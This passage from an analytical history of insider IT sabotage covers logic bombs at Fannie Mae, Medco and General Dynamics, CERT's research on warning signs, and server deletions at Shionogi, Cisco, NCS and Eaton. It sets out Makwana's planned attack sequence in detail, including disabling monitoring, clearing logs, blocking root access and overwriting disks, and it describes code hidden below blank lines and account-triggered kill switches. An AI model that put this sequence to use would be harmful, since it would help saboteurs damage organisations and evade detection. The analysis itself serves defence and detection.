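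Makwana hid the code in a script that already had permission to run. At 9:00 every morning, the script ran on one of the company's live, or production, servers and checked that all the servers had two working connections to their storage. He left the check intact, added about a page of blank lines below it and put his own instructions underneath. Anyone who opened the file would have seen the check and then what looked like the end. The rest of his code was in a hidden folder on the development server. Each morning his instructions would start, check the date and stop if it was before 31 January 2009.

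### The planned order of the damage

According to Nye's affidavit, the script would have started at 9:00 a.m. on Saturday, 31 January. It would have fetched the remaining files from the development server, then acted against the company's engineers before it changed any data.

The logic bomb would first have blocked the monitoring system, so for 61 minutes no engineer would have received an alert about any machine in the company. In Schwartau's terms, that could have added an hour to detection time, unless someone noticed the trouble directly, as Rodriguez did at UBS when her screen froze. That was less likely on a Saturday, when fewer people would have been at their screens.

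Next, the script would have disabled logins to the server it was running from and to that server's backup, so an engineer who guessed the source of the trouble could not have logged in to stop it.

The script would have listed the production, contingency and backup servers and spread to all of them. On each one it would have disabled logins, so that an engineer trying to log in would see only the words "Server Graveyard". It would also have cleared the logs, including those of Makwana's activity on 24 October, which would have slowed any investigation into what had happened and who was responsible. It would then have cut off the device the company used to manage root passwords, so nobody could have regained control by resetting them.

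The script would have attacked the data only after all this, by writing zeros over it. Fragments of Omega's deleted programs had survived, but overwriting leaves none, so Fannie Mae would have depended entirely on copies that the script could not reach. The script would also have destroyed the backup software on the servers, and technicians would have had to install a new operating system on each machine before restoring it. It would also have removed the software on the critical servers that keeps a service running when one machine fails.

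Last, it would have switched off every server and disabled the means of turning them on remotely, so someone would have had to go to a data centre and start them by hand. The script would then have run again from a different server, to reach any machines the first run had missed, before erasing its own files.

This order would have left the engineers little to do in the first hour except cut the power, which would have saved whatever the script had not yet overwritten. They might have had some time to do it, because overwriting a disk takes far longer than deleting its files. If a server held 500 gigabytes and could write 50 megabytes a second, plausible figures for the time, filling it with zeros would take nearly three hours. Almost two-thirds of the disk would still be intact when the alerts came back after 61 minutes. But a partly overwritten server might not have been much use, and the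 engineers would still have had to realize that they needed to cut the power.

Nobody knows whether the script would have worked. BetaNews called the plot "incompetently implemented", but Nye reports no fault in the payload. There may still have been one, since Lin presumably didn't notice the fault in his own code until it failed on his birthday.

All the damage estimates are second-hand and predate the trial. Nye wrote that the company's engineers expected millions of dollars in damage and at least a week of reduced or halted operations. *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (Prince, 2009) attributed that estimate to Nye herself, and it has often been mistaken for the FBI's own. In *Thwarting an Internal Hacker*, the security writer Bruce Schneier stated as fact that Fannie Mae would have shut down for at least a week, and he thought "millions" sounded low.

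Sources also differ on the number of servers. Nye gives about 4,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) gives "almost 5,000", without explaining the difference. The script was written to compile its own list of targets, so it would have attacked every server it listed, whatever the total.

### Day 5 of 99

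On Wednesday 29 October, a senior Unix engineer, whom Nye calls SK, had the storage check open and scrolled past the blank lines. Nye wrote that SK did so "only by chance". The engineers removed the whole script from the server that day. SK and his supervisors then locked down access to all the servers while they looked for more malicious code and its author.

Makwana planted the code on 24 October, 99 days before it was set to run on 31 January. SK found it on day 5, with 94 days to spare. Within about a week of the planting, staff had checked all the servers and all the legitimate scripts twice. If P is the time from planting to trigger, Schwartau's condition that P exceed D + R was easily met, because P was 99 days and D + R was about seven, even counting the search for further copies. SK would have had the same 94 days even if the script could have wiped the network in one second.

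SK could also have found the script much later and still been in time. If the search and the double check took three days, the critical detection point was 28 January. Removing the one script took less than a day, so even finding it on 30 January would probably have been enough.

The early discovery also helped the investigators, because the payload had not yet run and the logs that Makwana meant it to erase on 31 January were still there. Only ten to twenty people had access to the production server, and SK saw Makwana's username in the development server's log for 24 October. Network records tied the login to Makwana's laptop, which held temporary files named in the same unusual style as the malicious ones. A jury convicted him on 4 October 2010, and he was sentenced to 41 months in prison, the same sentence Lloyd had received for a bomb that did go off. Makwana's last appeal ended with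 *Makwana v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court's one-line refusal to hear the case.

Makwana had chosen how long the logic bomb would wait. Techdirt's *Fired Engineer Tried To Wipe Out All Fannie Mae Computers* (2009) pointed out that the attack might have worked if he had set it for the same day or the next morning. The storage check next ran at 9:00 a.m. on Saturday 25 October, sixteen and a half hours after the last activity on his laptop and four days before SK found the logic bomb. If he had tied the trigger to the closing of his account, it would have gone off that same Saturday, because the procurement department had closed the account the night before.

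Techdirt suggested that he waited to deflect blame. If so, the delay would have helped him little, because the script would have wiped the logs anyway. Mike Worman, who had reviewed the UBS code, wrote for SANS that the UBS and Fannie Mae cases were "eerily similar" except that Duronio's bomb went off on time. The Fannie Mae code also had to stay hidden for 99 days after the insider left, compared with ten days at UBS.

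### How much was luck

| | General Dynamics | Medco | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | March 1991 | 2 or 3 October 2003 | 24 October 2008 |
| Trigger date | 24 May 1991 | 23 April 2004, then 23 April 2005 | 31 January 2009 |
| Planned dormancy | 54 to 84 days | 204 days, then 569 in all | 99 days |
| Found | April or early May 1991 | 1 January 2005 (day 457) | 29 October 2008 (day 5) |
| Time to spare | About two to seven weeks | 112 days | 94 days |
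| How | A programmer came across it by accident | An administrator was investigating a system error | An engineer scrolled past the blank lines |

None of the three companies found the code through a check designed to find it. Medco came closest, because administrators routinely investigate server errors, which regularly leads them to read scripts they would otherwise leave alone. Medco still took 457 days to find the code, and a bug in Lin's code had prevented damage in the meantime.

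Schneier thought that the discovery at Fannie Mae was "pure luck". He inferred that the company had no process for a second person to check each change to the servers, and supposed that one would have been too expensive. A narrower check might have been affordable. After SK found the script, engineers compared copies of the servers from 21 and 25 October and saw what had changed. A program that made the same comparison every night could have flagged the hidden folder on the first day. Someone would still have had to pick it out from all the legitimate changes that engineers made that week, which would have been most of the work. In an earlier *Spotlight On* report, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) judged that change control might have exposed the code in all 15 cases they had collected, including Medco's.

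Each extra week that Makwana added to the wait also gave Fannie Mae's engineers more time to find the script by luck. Medco's administrators made one discovery in 457 days, a rate of about 0.2 per cent a day. At that rate, Fannie Mae's engineers would have had about a 1 per cent chance of finding the script by day 5, and about a 20 per cent chance of finding it at some point in the 99 days before 31 January. A rate taken from a single case is very rough, but it suggests that SK's early discovery was a fluke, while a discovery at some point before 31 January was not so unlikely.

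Where the insiders hid their code also affected the odds of discovery. Lin and Makwana both put it in scripts their companies already used, where it could run without attracting attention. But colleagues have reasons to open such scripts, and they read the more important ones more often.

Schneier mentions that banks make key employees take their two weeks' holiday all at once, so that whoever fills in has a chance to uncover a fraud. Employers could likewise hand an administrator's scripts to a colleague for two weeks. This might have caught Lin, whose code was on Medco's servers for more than a year while he worked there, but probably not Makwana, who planted his code on his last afternoon.

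### The cases that nobody records

Three discoveries are too few to show how often companies find a logic bomb in time, and many other bombs, whether found in time or not, probably went unrecorded. A company that finds one can delete it and tell nobody. Even UBS, whose bomb had already gone off in full view of its brokers, asked for a secret trial. When Lin was sentenced, the US attorney for New Jersey, Christopher Christie, praised Medco for going to the government quickly and encouraged other companies to do the same, which suggests that some did not.

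Some logic bombs that fail are never found. If Lin had forgotten about his code after April 2004, it might have stayed on the servers until Medco scrapped them. Others may succeed but be mistaken for ordinary faults. Lauffenburger designed his to look like one, and if it had worked, General Dynamics might have recorded it as a database failure and paid for an expensive consultant.

In a single attack, some logic bombs can go off while others are found in time. Cappelli and colleagues describe a contractor who planted logic bombs on five servers after his client gave the work to another firm. Three of the servers went down, and an administrator then found the code on the other two before it ran. The first failures gave a warning that would have come too late if all five servers had gone down together.

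The discovered cases are also a skewed sample, because a bomb with a longer delay gives people more time to find it. If 1,000 logic bombs were set to go off after one day and another 1,000 after 99 days, then at the rough daily rate from Medco, colleagues would find about two of the first group in time and about 195 of the second. Anyone who studied only the discovered bombs would conclude that nearly all the insiders had chosen the 99-day delay, when half had chosen a single day.

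## 2005 to 2013: what collected cases showed about timing and warning signs

A single case cannot show how much warning insiders usually give. In 2002 researchers at CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began collecting cases with the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider set out to sabotage an American organisation or harm someone in it. It excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information. The study gives no names, but its opening example is plainly Omega Engineering.

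The team found the cases in news archives, court databases and Secret Service files. For each case, they worked back from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea, using court records, investigators' reports and interviews to answer several hundred questions. They interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but only one of the insiders. Most of what the study reports about motive therefore comes from the companies, police and prosecutors.

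About 86 per cent of the insiders held technical jobs, and employers had given 90 per cent of them administrator or other privileged access when they started. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent had left. Only 39 per cent used a script, a program or some other fairly sophisticated tool. The rest typed ordinary commands, talked people into helping them or took advantage of an unlocked room. Most of these insiders therefore worked at human speed, so the study's averages apply only loosely to logic bombs.

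### What colleagues noticed

Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of cases. A particular event or series of events prompted 92 per cent of the insiders to act, most often a dismissal (47 per cent), a dispute with an employer (20 per cent) or a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). Before the attack, 80 per cent had behaved in ways that worried someone, such as arriving late, arguing or working badly. In 31 per cent of cases someone else, usually a co-worker, knew something about the plan.

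One network manager used to leave work without notice and watch his colleagues from home through a webcam he had set up in the computer room. They thought he was doing this because he was a "weird tech guy", and recent changes in management had made them afraid of losing their own jobs if they complained. After the company dismissed him and stopped his severance cheque, he phoned a former colleague and said he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down. The colleague told nobody. The attack halted the company's trade and communications for two and a half days. The vice president for information services first heard about the call while talking to the researchers.

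The webcam was evidence only that he was a difficult colleague, but the phone call included a target and a method, so the company could have acted on it the same day. Threats of that kind occurred in 20 per cent of the cases, and only one insider threatened the target directly.

### What the computers showed

Warning signs on the computers were rarer. Keeney and colleagues found technical preparation in 27 per cent of cases, such as testing a logic bomb, sabotaging backups or installing a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). An irregularity in the data or the system revealed 63 per cent of the attacks, and a system failure revealed 42 per cent. Both were involved in 10 per cent, so about 95 per cent involved at least one. In 71 per cent of cases, the people who noticed included someone outside the security staff, sometimes a customer.

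System logs helped to identify the insider afterwards in 70 per cent of cases, but reading them earlier might not have prevented all of these attacks. Many insiders used a colleague's account or one they had secretly created, and in 92 per cent of the cases with a compromised account, the account had not looked suspicious before the first incident.

Even visible damage did not always lead people to the cause. One company reprimanded a Unix administrator and disabled his accounts. He came back the next working day to resign, but first got to a restricted workstation and planted a logic bomb, which deleted every file on three servers several days later. Outside consultants spent five days restoring the files. Two days after that, the servers lost them again. The consultants did not find the script, which was set to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday, until their second visit. The company put its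 total loss at $237,550.

These figures show late detection partly because the researchers started from the damage, and that method rarely turns up a bomb that a colleague quietly removed. One of the 49 cases involved a bomb that never went off, but the insider had planted it to frame his supervisor for a network crash.

### The MERIT model of escalating sabotage

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) modelled how sabotage develops, using the 30 of the 49 cases that had enough information. They called the model MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat).

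In the model, an employee comes to expect some freedom, status or reward, and lax management lets the expectation grow. Then something frustrates that expectation, such as a small bonus, a new supervisor who enforces the rules, or a dismissal. The employee becomes disgruntled and starts behaving badly. The employer responds with a reprimand or a restriction, which stops some people and makes others angrier. Those who get angrier may begin technical preparations, and each hidden account they create makes the next step easier to conceal.

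A second feedback loop, which Moore and colleagues call the "trust trap", involves the employer. Managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less, so they find fewer signs of trouble, conclude that the risk is low and trust their staff even more.

In 97 per cent of the 30 cases the insider's behaviour had worried supervisors or colleagues, and in 87 per cent the insider had taken technical steps that the organisation failed to detect. But the categories are so broad that most offices have several people who would fit them. Worrying behaviour includes lateness, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code. Stressful events include divorce and a death in the family, and the technical steps include failing to document software and using the internet inappropriately at work.

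Moore and colleagues write that comparisons of this kind cannot be generalised "with any degree of confidence", and that their proposed remedies rest on expert opinion because the case files rarely showed whether a remedy had worked. They built MERIT for training workshops. It is best read as an account of how these 30 cases unfolded, and managers cannot use it to calculate who will attack.

### How long before the attack the signs appeared

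MERIT puts events in order but does not give the time between them. Claycomb, Huth and colleagues published preliminary observations on timing in *Chronological Examination of Insider Threat Sabotage* (2012). For *Identifying indicators of insider threats* (2013), they drew up a timeline of each case, marked the point of damage as "zero hour" and looked for earlier malicious acts that had prepared the attack without yet doing harm. In nearly 71 per cent of cases, no such act was observable or it came less than a day before the attack. Most of the earlier signs were behavioural, and nearly a third of the technical ones involved installing software.

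This differs from MERIT's 87 per cent because MERIT counted undocumented software as a technical sign, while Claycomb and colleagues looked only for malicious acts that someone could have observed. By their stricter count, about 29 per cent of insiders gave a day or more of warning, close to the 27 per cent with technical preparation in the 2005 study. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CERT's researchers repeatedly drew on the same growing collection of cases.

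If these figures are roughly right, the logic bombs at UBS and Fannie Mae were unusual in lying dormant for weeks. More often, a saboteur was visibly unhappy for some time but left evidence on the computers less than a day before the attack, or none at all.

Flynn, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, measured the time from another event, the end of the insider's employment. They took 46 sabotage cases from CERT's database and reported that 57 per cent of those with usable dates began within 60 days before or after the insider left or gave notice. Their chart of departures covers 28 cases:

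| Start of the attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| More than 50 days before leaving | 2 |
| 1 to 50 days before leaving | 3 |
| On the day of leaving | 8 |
| 1 to 14 days after leaving | 3 |
| 15 to 49 days after leaving | 5 |
| 50 to 99 days after leaving | 4 |
| 100 days or more after leaving | 3 |

The chart does not quite match the text. It shows 19 of the 28 attacks (68 per cent) within about 50 days of departure. The finer divisions of the original show 16 (57 per cent) within about 30 days, so the headline figure may describe a 30-day window or come from a slightly different set of cases. The text also says that the majority of attacks happened on the day of termination, but the chart shows only eight of the 28 on that day.

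Of the 28 attacks, 23 began on the day of departure or later, which is a good reason to close every account before telling someone they are dismissed. In 17 of the 27 cases where this was known, the insider got into the systems after the job had ended. Logic bombs are hard to assign a single start date, though. Makwana's at Fannie Mae would fall into a different timing category depending on whether a researcher used the day he planted it or the trigger date.

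Flynn and colleagues called their results "supporting but inconclusive". Only three cases, for instance, had a known resignation date, and in those the attacks began 0, 3 and 203 days later.

### How a second person could have caught the code

Logic bombs were rare even in CERT's collection. In their 2008 review, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues found that insiders had used programming techniques in only 15 of more than 200 cases. They counted six insiders who used logic bombs, though their case summaries describe seven if we include a "time bomb" that altered or deleted more than 50,000 debtors' accounts at a credit firm. They thought change control might have exposed the altered code in all 15 cases, but that depends on how the change control system works.

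Under change control, a programmer who wants to alter an important script submits the new version instead of installing it. Software compares it with the old version and lists every line that differs. A second person checks the list against the stated reason for the change, then approves or refuses it. The release system installs the approved version, and the programmer cannot install anything else.

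A small change is easy to see in such a list. At one state agency, a manager in the computing department disabled a line of code that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function. The manager then committed fraud for more than two years without triggering a notice. A reviewer would have seen the altered line and could have asked why the notices had to stop. The list would also have shown Makwana's code despite his blank lines, because a comparison lists new lines wherever they are.

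To catch code that gets past approval, Keeney and colleagues recommended regularly comparing each machine with a clean record, the kind of check that could have exposed the UBS bomb. Every approved release updates the record, so any remaining difference is either a mistake or something nobody approved. If the comparison runs nightly, detection takes at most a day, plus the time someone needs to investigate the difference. That is fast enough to stop a bomb set to go off in three weeks. But if 71 per cent of saboteurs leave less than a day's technical warning, an employer could rely on a nightly check to catch the sabotage in time in at most three out of ten cases.

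Some of the organisations in the 2008 review already had tools that recorded changes to critical software. According to Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, these failed either because the tool let people release software without approval from a trusted second person, or because nobody audited the record for unauthorised changes, so it could help only the investigators afterwards.

Individual cases suggest further weaknesses in change control. A programmer added two lines to his company's main product that would insert the letter "i" at random into customers' data transmissions. He made the change from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so the tool recorded it under the boss's name. The code began to run five months after he left. At another firm, a manager altered a program so that it saved everyone's new passwords in readable form. He was the only person on the staff who knew the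 program existed, so probably no one else could have reviewed the change. CERT's conference slides *Insider Threat RSA 2010* (2010) also list privileged users as a problem for change control.

The finding about all 15 cases is a judgement that experts made afterwards, knowing which lines were malicious. They included one case, a defaced website, while admitting that it may not have involved programming. A reviewer with many changes to approve in a short time would do worse than these experts. Still, approval by a second person, unlike the other remedies, doesn't require anyone to guess which insiders are angry.

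### The people who were angry and did nothing

These studies covered only people who attacked. To know whether a warning sign is useful, an employer also needs to know how often it appears in people who never attack, and CERT had not collected that data.

Flynn and colleagues use an example from CERT's own work to show why saboteurs should be compared with the general population. About 30 per cent of the saboteurs in CERT's database had been arrested before, but a 2011 study found that about the same share of all Americans have been arrested by the age of 23. On those figures, an arrest record does not help predict sabotage.

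A warning sign that is more common among saboteurs can still be of little use, because saboteurs are so rare. The finding was that 80 per cent of saboteurs had behaved worryingly. If, to use invented figures, 10 in every 100,000 technical staff commit sabotage in a given year and 10 per cent of the others behave worryingly too, then 8 saboteurs and 9,999 other people show the sign. An employee who shows it is eight times as likely as the average employee to be a saboteur, but the chance is still only about 1 in 1,250. A renamed delete command on a server is much stronger evidence, since few innocent administrators would have a reason to leave one there.

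The collection is also skewed towards reported cases. Prosecutors charged 90 per cent of the insiders in the 2005 study, and Keeney and colleagues note that organisations often do not report attacks because the damage is small, the evidence is weak or they fear publicity. In their critical review of the field, *Insider Threat Detection*, Schoenherr and Thomson add that well-known studies draw on the same or closely related American databases, which most outside researchers cannot inspect. They also object that these studies do not compare insider attacks with normal behaviour at work or with misconduct that never becomes an attack.

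Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. A researcher who knows that a man later wiped the servers will read more into his lateness than his manager did at the time. Even the coding of basic facts was uncertain, because Flynn and colleagues had four people entering data and had not yet shown that the four agreed to an acceptable standard.

Acting on weak signs can also do harm. Flynn and colleagues warn that loyal employees may feel distrusted if their employer watches them more closely around a departure. Moore and colleagues say that excessive monitoring can make people feel "Big Brother" is watching and lower morale and productivity. MERIT implies that such monitoring might even create some of the resentment it is meant to find. These concerns apply less to change control, which treats everyone's code alike.

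### Newer figures

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this work on the timing of sabotage, and none of the later figures cited here shows how long an employer had to react. The statistics in the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) have similar limits to the earlier work, since they cover only malicious incidents in the United States with publicly available information. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) uses surveys from 2004 to 2018, in which between 34 and 55 per cent of organisations reported an insider incident, depending on the year. Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* cites a 2025 survey in which 22 per cent of data breaches came from inside the organisation, and nearly half of those were malicious.

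Watching the weeks around a departure has nevertheless been put into practice. DTEX, a company that sells monitoring software, describes a recent investigation in which a review of the 60 days after an engineer left found a script before it triggered. The main danger was that it would delete user accounts en masse. This is a single success reported by the vendor, but the review found the script because someone had set out to look for one, which had not happened at General Dynamics, Medco or Fannie Mae.

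## 2011 to 2023: deletion through remote consoles, scripts and account triggers

Duronio had to copy his code onto more than 1,000 computers to damage UBS's branches on one morning, and someone might have found it before it ran. Over the following years, many companies moved their servers onto virtual machines, which an insider could destroy without copying code onto each one or waiting for it to run.

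A virtual machine is a computer made of software, with its own operating system and programs. Its disk is a large file on a physical computer, called a host, which can run several virtual machines. Administrators control the hosts through a management console, a program that lists the virtual machines and can start, copy or delete any of them over the network. In cloud computing, a company rents its virtual machines from a provider such as Amazon. Administrators often manage these with scripts, which log in with a secret key instead of a typed password.

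Deletion is a normal function of these tools because administrators routinely retire old machines. An insider with a working login or key does not have to hide anything on the servers, so a nightly comparison of the servers' files with a clean record would find nothing. The insider can delete the first server seconds after logging in, so there may be no dormant period like the one that left Fannie Mae 94 days to spare.

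Jason Cornish, Sudhish Ramesh and Kandula Nagaraju each deleted a company's servers in this way months after leaving it. The three companies had left some form of access open for four months or more, whereas Fannie Mae closed Makwana's account several hours too late.

### Jason Cornish at Shionogi, 2011

Cornish worked in IT for the American subsidiary of Shionogi, a Japanese drug maker. He resigned in July 2010 after a dispute with management, but the company kept him on as a consultant for two more months, according to Computerwoche's *Fired techie created virtual chaos at pharma company*. Soon after he left, it announced layoffs that would affect his friend and former supervisor. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Shionogi IT Employee Pleads Guilty to the Destructive Hacking* quotes court papers saying that the supervisor then refused to return certain network passwords, and that Shionogi suspended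 and later fired him. (Daily Voice attributes the refusal to Cornish, probably by mistake.)

Shionogi did not change all its passwords even after that quarrel. Cornish began breaking into the network around 1 October, and the FBI counted at least 20 intrusions before the attack. On 13 January 2011 he used a company account to install VMware's vSphere management console on one of Shionogi's servers.

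The "secretly installed software program" that prosecutors described was an ordinary commercial product, not malware, according to flyingpenguin's *Shionogi vSphere Breach*. The only problem was its location, since Shionogi's officials told investigators that nobody had a legitimate reason to run it on that server. It would never have done anything by itself, but someone who found it during the three weeks it stayed there could have closed the account and stopped the attack.

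At 6 a.m. on 3 February, Cornish spent $4.96 at a McDonald's in Smyrna, Georgia. About five minutes later he connected through the restaurant's wireless network, opened the console and deleted the contents of 15 hosts. SC Media, citing court documents, reports that he did this one host at a time. No account mentions a script, so he probably gave each command himself. The hosts held 88 servers, so each command deleted about six. These servers ran the company's email, order tracking and financial software.

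For several days Shionogi's staff could not ship products, write cheques or send email. Daily Voice reported a cost of $300,000, but prosecutors quoted in IEEE Spectrum put it at about $800,000. The higher figure is more reliable, because the judge ordered Cornish to repay $812,567.

### Sudhish Ramesh at Cisco, 2018

Ramesh worked at Cisco until April 2018 on the systems behind Webex Teams, a service for video meetings and messages. Bradbury writes in *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* that automation was part of Ramesh's job. Webex Teams ran on virtual machines that Cisco rented from Amazon, and Ramesh's key to them still worked five months after he resigned.

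On 24 September 2018 he used his own Google Cloud account to run code that deleted 456 of the virtual machines. The deletion shut down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts for up to two weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers.

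Cisco probably noticed the outage the same day. Burbick wrote in *Cisco Webex Goes Down* (2018) that the company's status page first reported it at 9:22 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, which was 24 September, the date in Ramesh's plea agreement. Burbick's later article, *Cisco Webex Crawls Back to Operational* (2018), instead dates the first report to Tuesday 25 September.

Cisco took longer to explain the outage in public. In its first statement, reported in iTnews' *Cisco automatically deleted VMs hosting WebEx Teams*, it said that an automated script had deleted the machines and called this "a process issue, not a technical issue". It was still investigating why the script had run. iTnews treated the outage as Cisco's own mistake and compared it with one at IBM a month earlier, caused by a faulty change to a script. Cisco may have suspected more than it said. But it could not have distinguished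 sabotage from carelessness by the deletions alone, because a saboteur's script and a careless engineer's can send the same instructions with equally valid keys.

Cisco could create new virtual machines from anywhere, whereas UBS had needed to send technicians to its branches, but recovery was still slow. Most of the service was back by the afternoon of Friday 28 September, almost four days after the first report. Sharwood (2018), in *Cisco’s WebEx Teams still wobbling, a week after wipeout*, found three services still running poorly on 3 October.

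Ramesh never explained in court why he did it. He pleaded guilty to damaging the system recklessly, which meant admitting that he knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. His computer contained searches on how to delete Amazon servers. He had launched the attack from his work computer, through a Google account in his own name that he paid for with his own credit card. Prosecutors said they were "perplexed" that an intelligent man had left such an obvious trail. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $15,000.

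Cornish had paid for his breakfast by card, and police found Nagaraju's deletion script on his laptop. The fear of being caught, which employers may rely on to deter people with privileged access, did little to stop these three.

### Kandula Nagaraju at NCS, 2023

NCS is a Singapore technology company with 13,000 employees, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Former IT consultant sentenced to 2.5 years*. Nagaraju was on a team of 20 that managed about 180 virtual servers, which NCS used to test new software before launch. The company ended his contract for poor performance, and his last day was 16 November 2022. He thought he had done good work and went home to India upset.

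CNA's *Fired employee accessed company's computer test system and deleted servers* recounts the rest of the case from court documents. The administrator login still worked, and Nagaraju used it six times between 6 and 17 January 2023. In February he moved back to Singapore for a new job and rented a room with a former NCS colleague, whose Wi-Fi he used to log in again on 23 February. During these sessions he wrote scripts, having found examples through Google, and tested whether they could delete the servers.

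Nagaraju got in 13 times in March. On 18 and 19 March he ran a script that deleted all 180 servers, one after another. The next day, the NCS team found they could not reach the system, tried unsuccessfully to fix it and then discovered that the servers were gone. NCS lost S$917,832 (about US$678,000), or roughly S$5,100 per server. The system held no sensitive information. A court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in prison. NDTV reported two years and six months, as did CNA before correcting it.

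Dissent (2024), in *Insider threat*, asks why NCS failed to notice servers disappearing one by one over two days. One reason may be that 18 March 2023 was a Saturday, and few people test software at the weekend. A test system also has no customers to complain when it stops. The script may also have run for much less than two days, since the dates would fit a run from just before midnight on Saturday to early Sunday.

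### What a ten-minute response would have saved

No public account of the three attacks gives both a start and an end time for the deletion, but it is possible to work out some limits. Suppose that the servers disappear at a steady rate and that someone stops the deletion ten minutes after it begins. If there are N servers and deleting them all would take P minutes, then the number saved is

N × (1 − 10/P)

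If P is ten minutes or less, the response saves nothing.

The two dates in the NCS case span at most 48 hours. If the script ran for all of that time, it deleted one of the 180 servers every 16 minutes, and stopping it after ten minutes would have saved 179. If it deleted one server a minute, stopping it then would have saved 170. All 180 would have been lost within ten minutes only if the script took no more than about 3.3 seconds per server.

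Shionogi had less time to respond. If Cornish took two minutes per host, he finished in half an hour and destroyed about three servers a minute. A response within ten minutes would then have saved ten hosts, which held about 59 servers. If he took less than 40 seconds per host, the same response would have saved none.

At Cisco, a ten-minute response would have helped only if the code deleted fewer than about 46 machines a minute. The code may well have run faster than that, because Amazon's service accepts one instruction that lists many machines.

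| | Shionogi, 2011 | Cisco, 2018 | NCS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access left open | Administrative passwords and a company account | A key to the machines at Amazon | An administrator login |
| Time since the insider left | Over four months | About five months | Four months |
| Done by hand | Installing the console and probably each deletion | Starting the code | Writing, testing and starting the script |
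| Done by script | Nothing on record | Deleting the machines | Deleting the machines |
| Servers deleted | 88, on 15 hosts | 456 | 180 |
| Duration of the deletion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, at most 48 hours |
| Recovery | Several days | About four days for most services, up to two weeks for some accounts | Not on record |

Nagaraju and Cornish both had enough time to do their deletions at human speed, because nobody was watching. Nagaraju would have needed six hours to delete 180 servers by hand, at two minutes each. He could have done that on the Saturday, and the team would still have found out after the weekend. Cornish apparently had no script, and started at about 6:05 a.m., when few people are at work.

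At Cisco, by contrast, the script probably reduced the company's chance of stopping the damage partway. Deleting 456 machines by hand at the same pace would have taken more than 15 hours, and customers of the round-the-clock service would probably have complained long before the end.

An automatic limit on deletions might have helped all three companies more than a faster human response. If each system had stopped after five deletions until a second person approved more, Cisco would have lost five machines and NCS five servers. Shionogi would have lost five hosts with about 29 servers, because each deletion in its console removed a whole host. iTnews similarly argued that nobody should have been able to delete such important machines at Cisco. A limit would have helped only if the insider could not switch it off.

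### The months of open access

Insiders who deleted virtual machines needed no dormant phase, but two of the three still gave their former employers plenty of time to detect them. Cornish's first known intrusion came about 125 days before his attack, and Nagaraju's came 71 days before his. Their employers could have noticed these logins, which were clearer warning signs than lateness or a bad temper because neither man had a legitimate reason to be on the network. Shionogi's firewall kept logs of remote connections, which the FBI later used to trace Cornish. No source mentions an earlier intrusion by Ramesh. The only warning sign may have been his key, which Cisco could have found by comparing its active keys with its list of current staff.

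Removing access promptly would have stopped all three attacks in the form they took, but that is harder than closing one account per person. Cornish used a company account and passwords he knew from his job, so Shionogi needed to change every password he might have known. Nagaraju may have used a login his whole team shared, though CNA does not say so. Keys like Ramesh's are easy to forget because scripts use them and nobody types them in. Companies also have to remove access quickly, since in the Akhter case of 2025 two dismissed contractors needed only minutes.

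### Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton, 2019

Davis Lu wrote code to disrupt his employer's systems if the company disabled his account. He had worked since 2007 as a software developer at a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, which prosecutors did not name but Weiner (2025) identifies as Eaton. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them.

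The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas man convicted of sabotaging his employer's computer systems* describes three kinds of code that the man had introduced by 4 August 2019. The first made programs endlessly start new tasks without finishing old ones, until the servers ran out of capacity and crashed or froze. The second deleted his colleagues' profile files. The third was a logic bomb that prosecutors called a "kill switch".

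The kill switch depended on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for keeping a central list of a company's user accounts, which other systems check when someone tries to log in. Lu's code checked the list to see whether his own account was still enabled. If anyone disabled that account, the code would lock out all the other users. He named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

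The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says this happened when the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. The department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Leave is more likely, because both releases say he was employed there until October. In both accounts, the company removed the access of an employee it no longer trusted, which triggered the code as Lu had designed.

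On the day he had to return the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command that made it unrecoverable. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. Two of his other programs were named "Hakai", Japanese for destruction, and "HunShui", which prosecutors translated from Chinese as sleep or lethargy.

A federal jury in Cleveland convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025 Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, and left the amount of restitution for later. Prosecutors put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

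### When closing the account is the trigger

Lin and Makwana had to guess at a date, but an account trigger goes off when the employer disables the insider's account, so the code does not lie dormant after the insider leaves. Omega had 21 days between Lloyd's dismissal and the damage, while Eaton had almost none.

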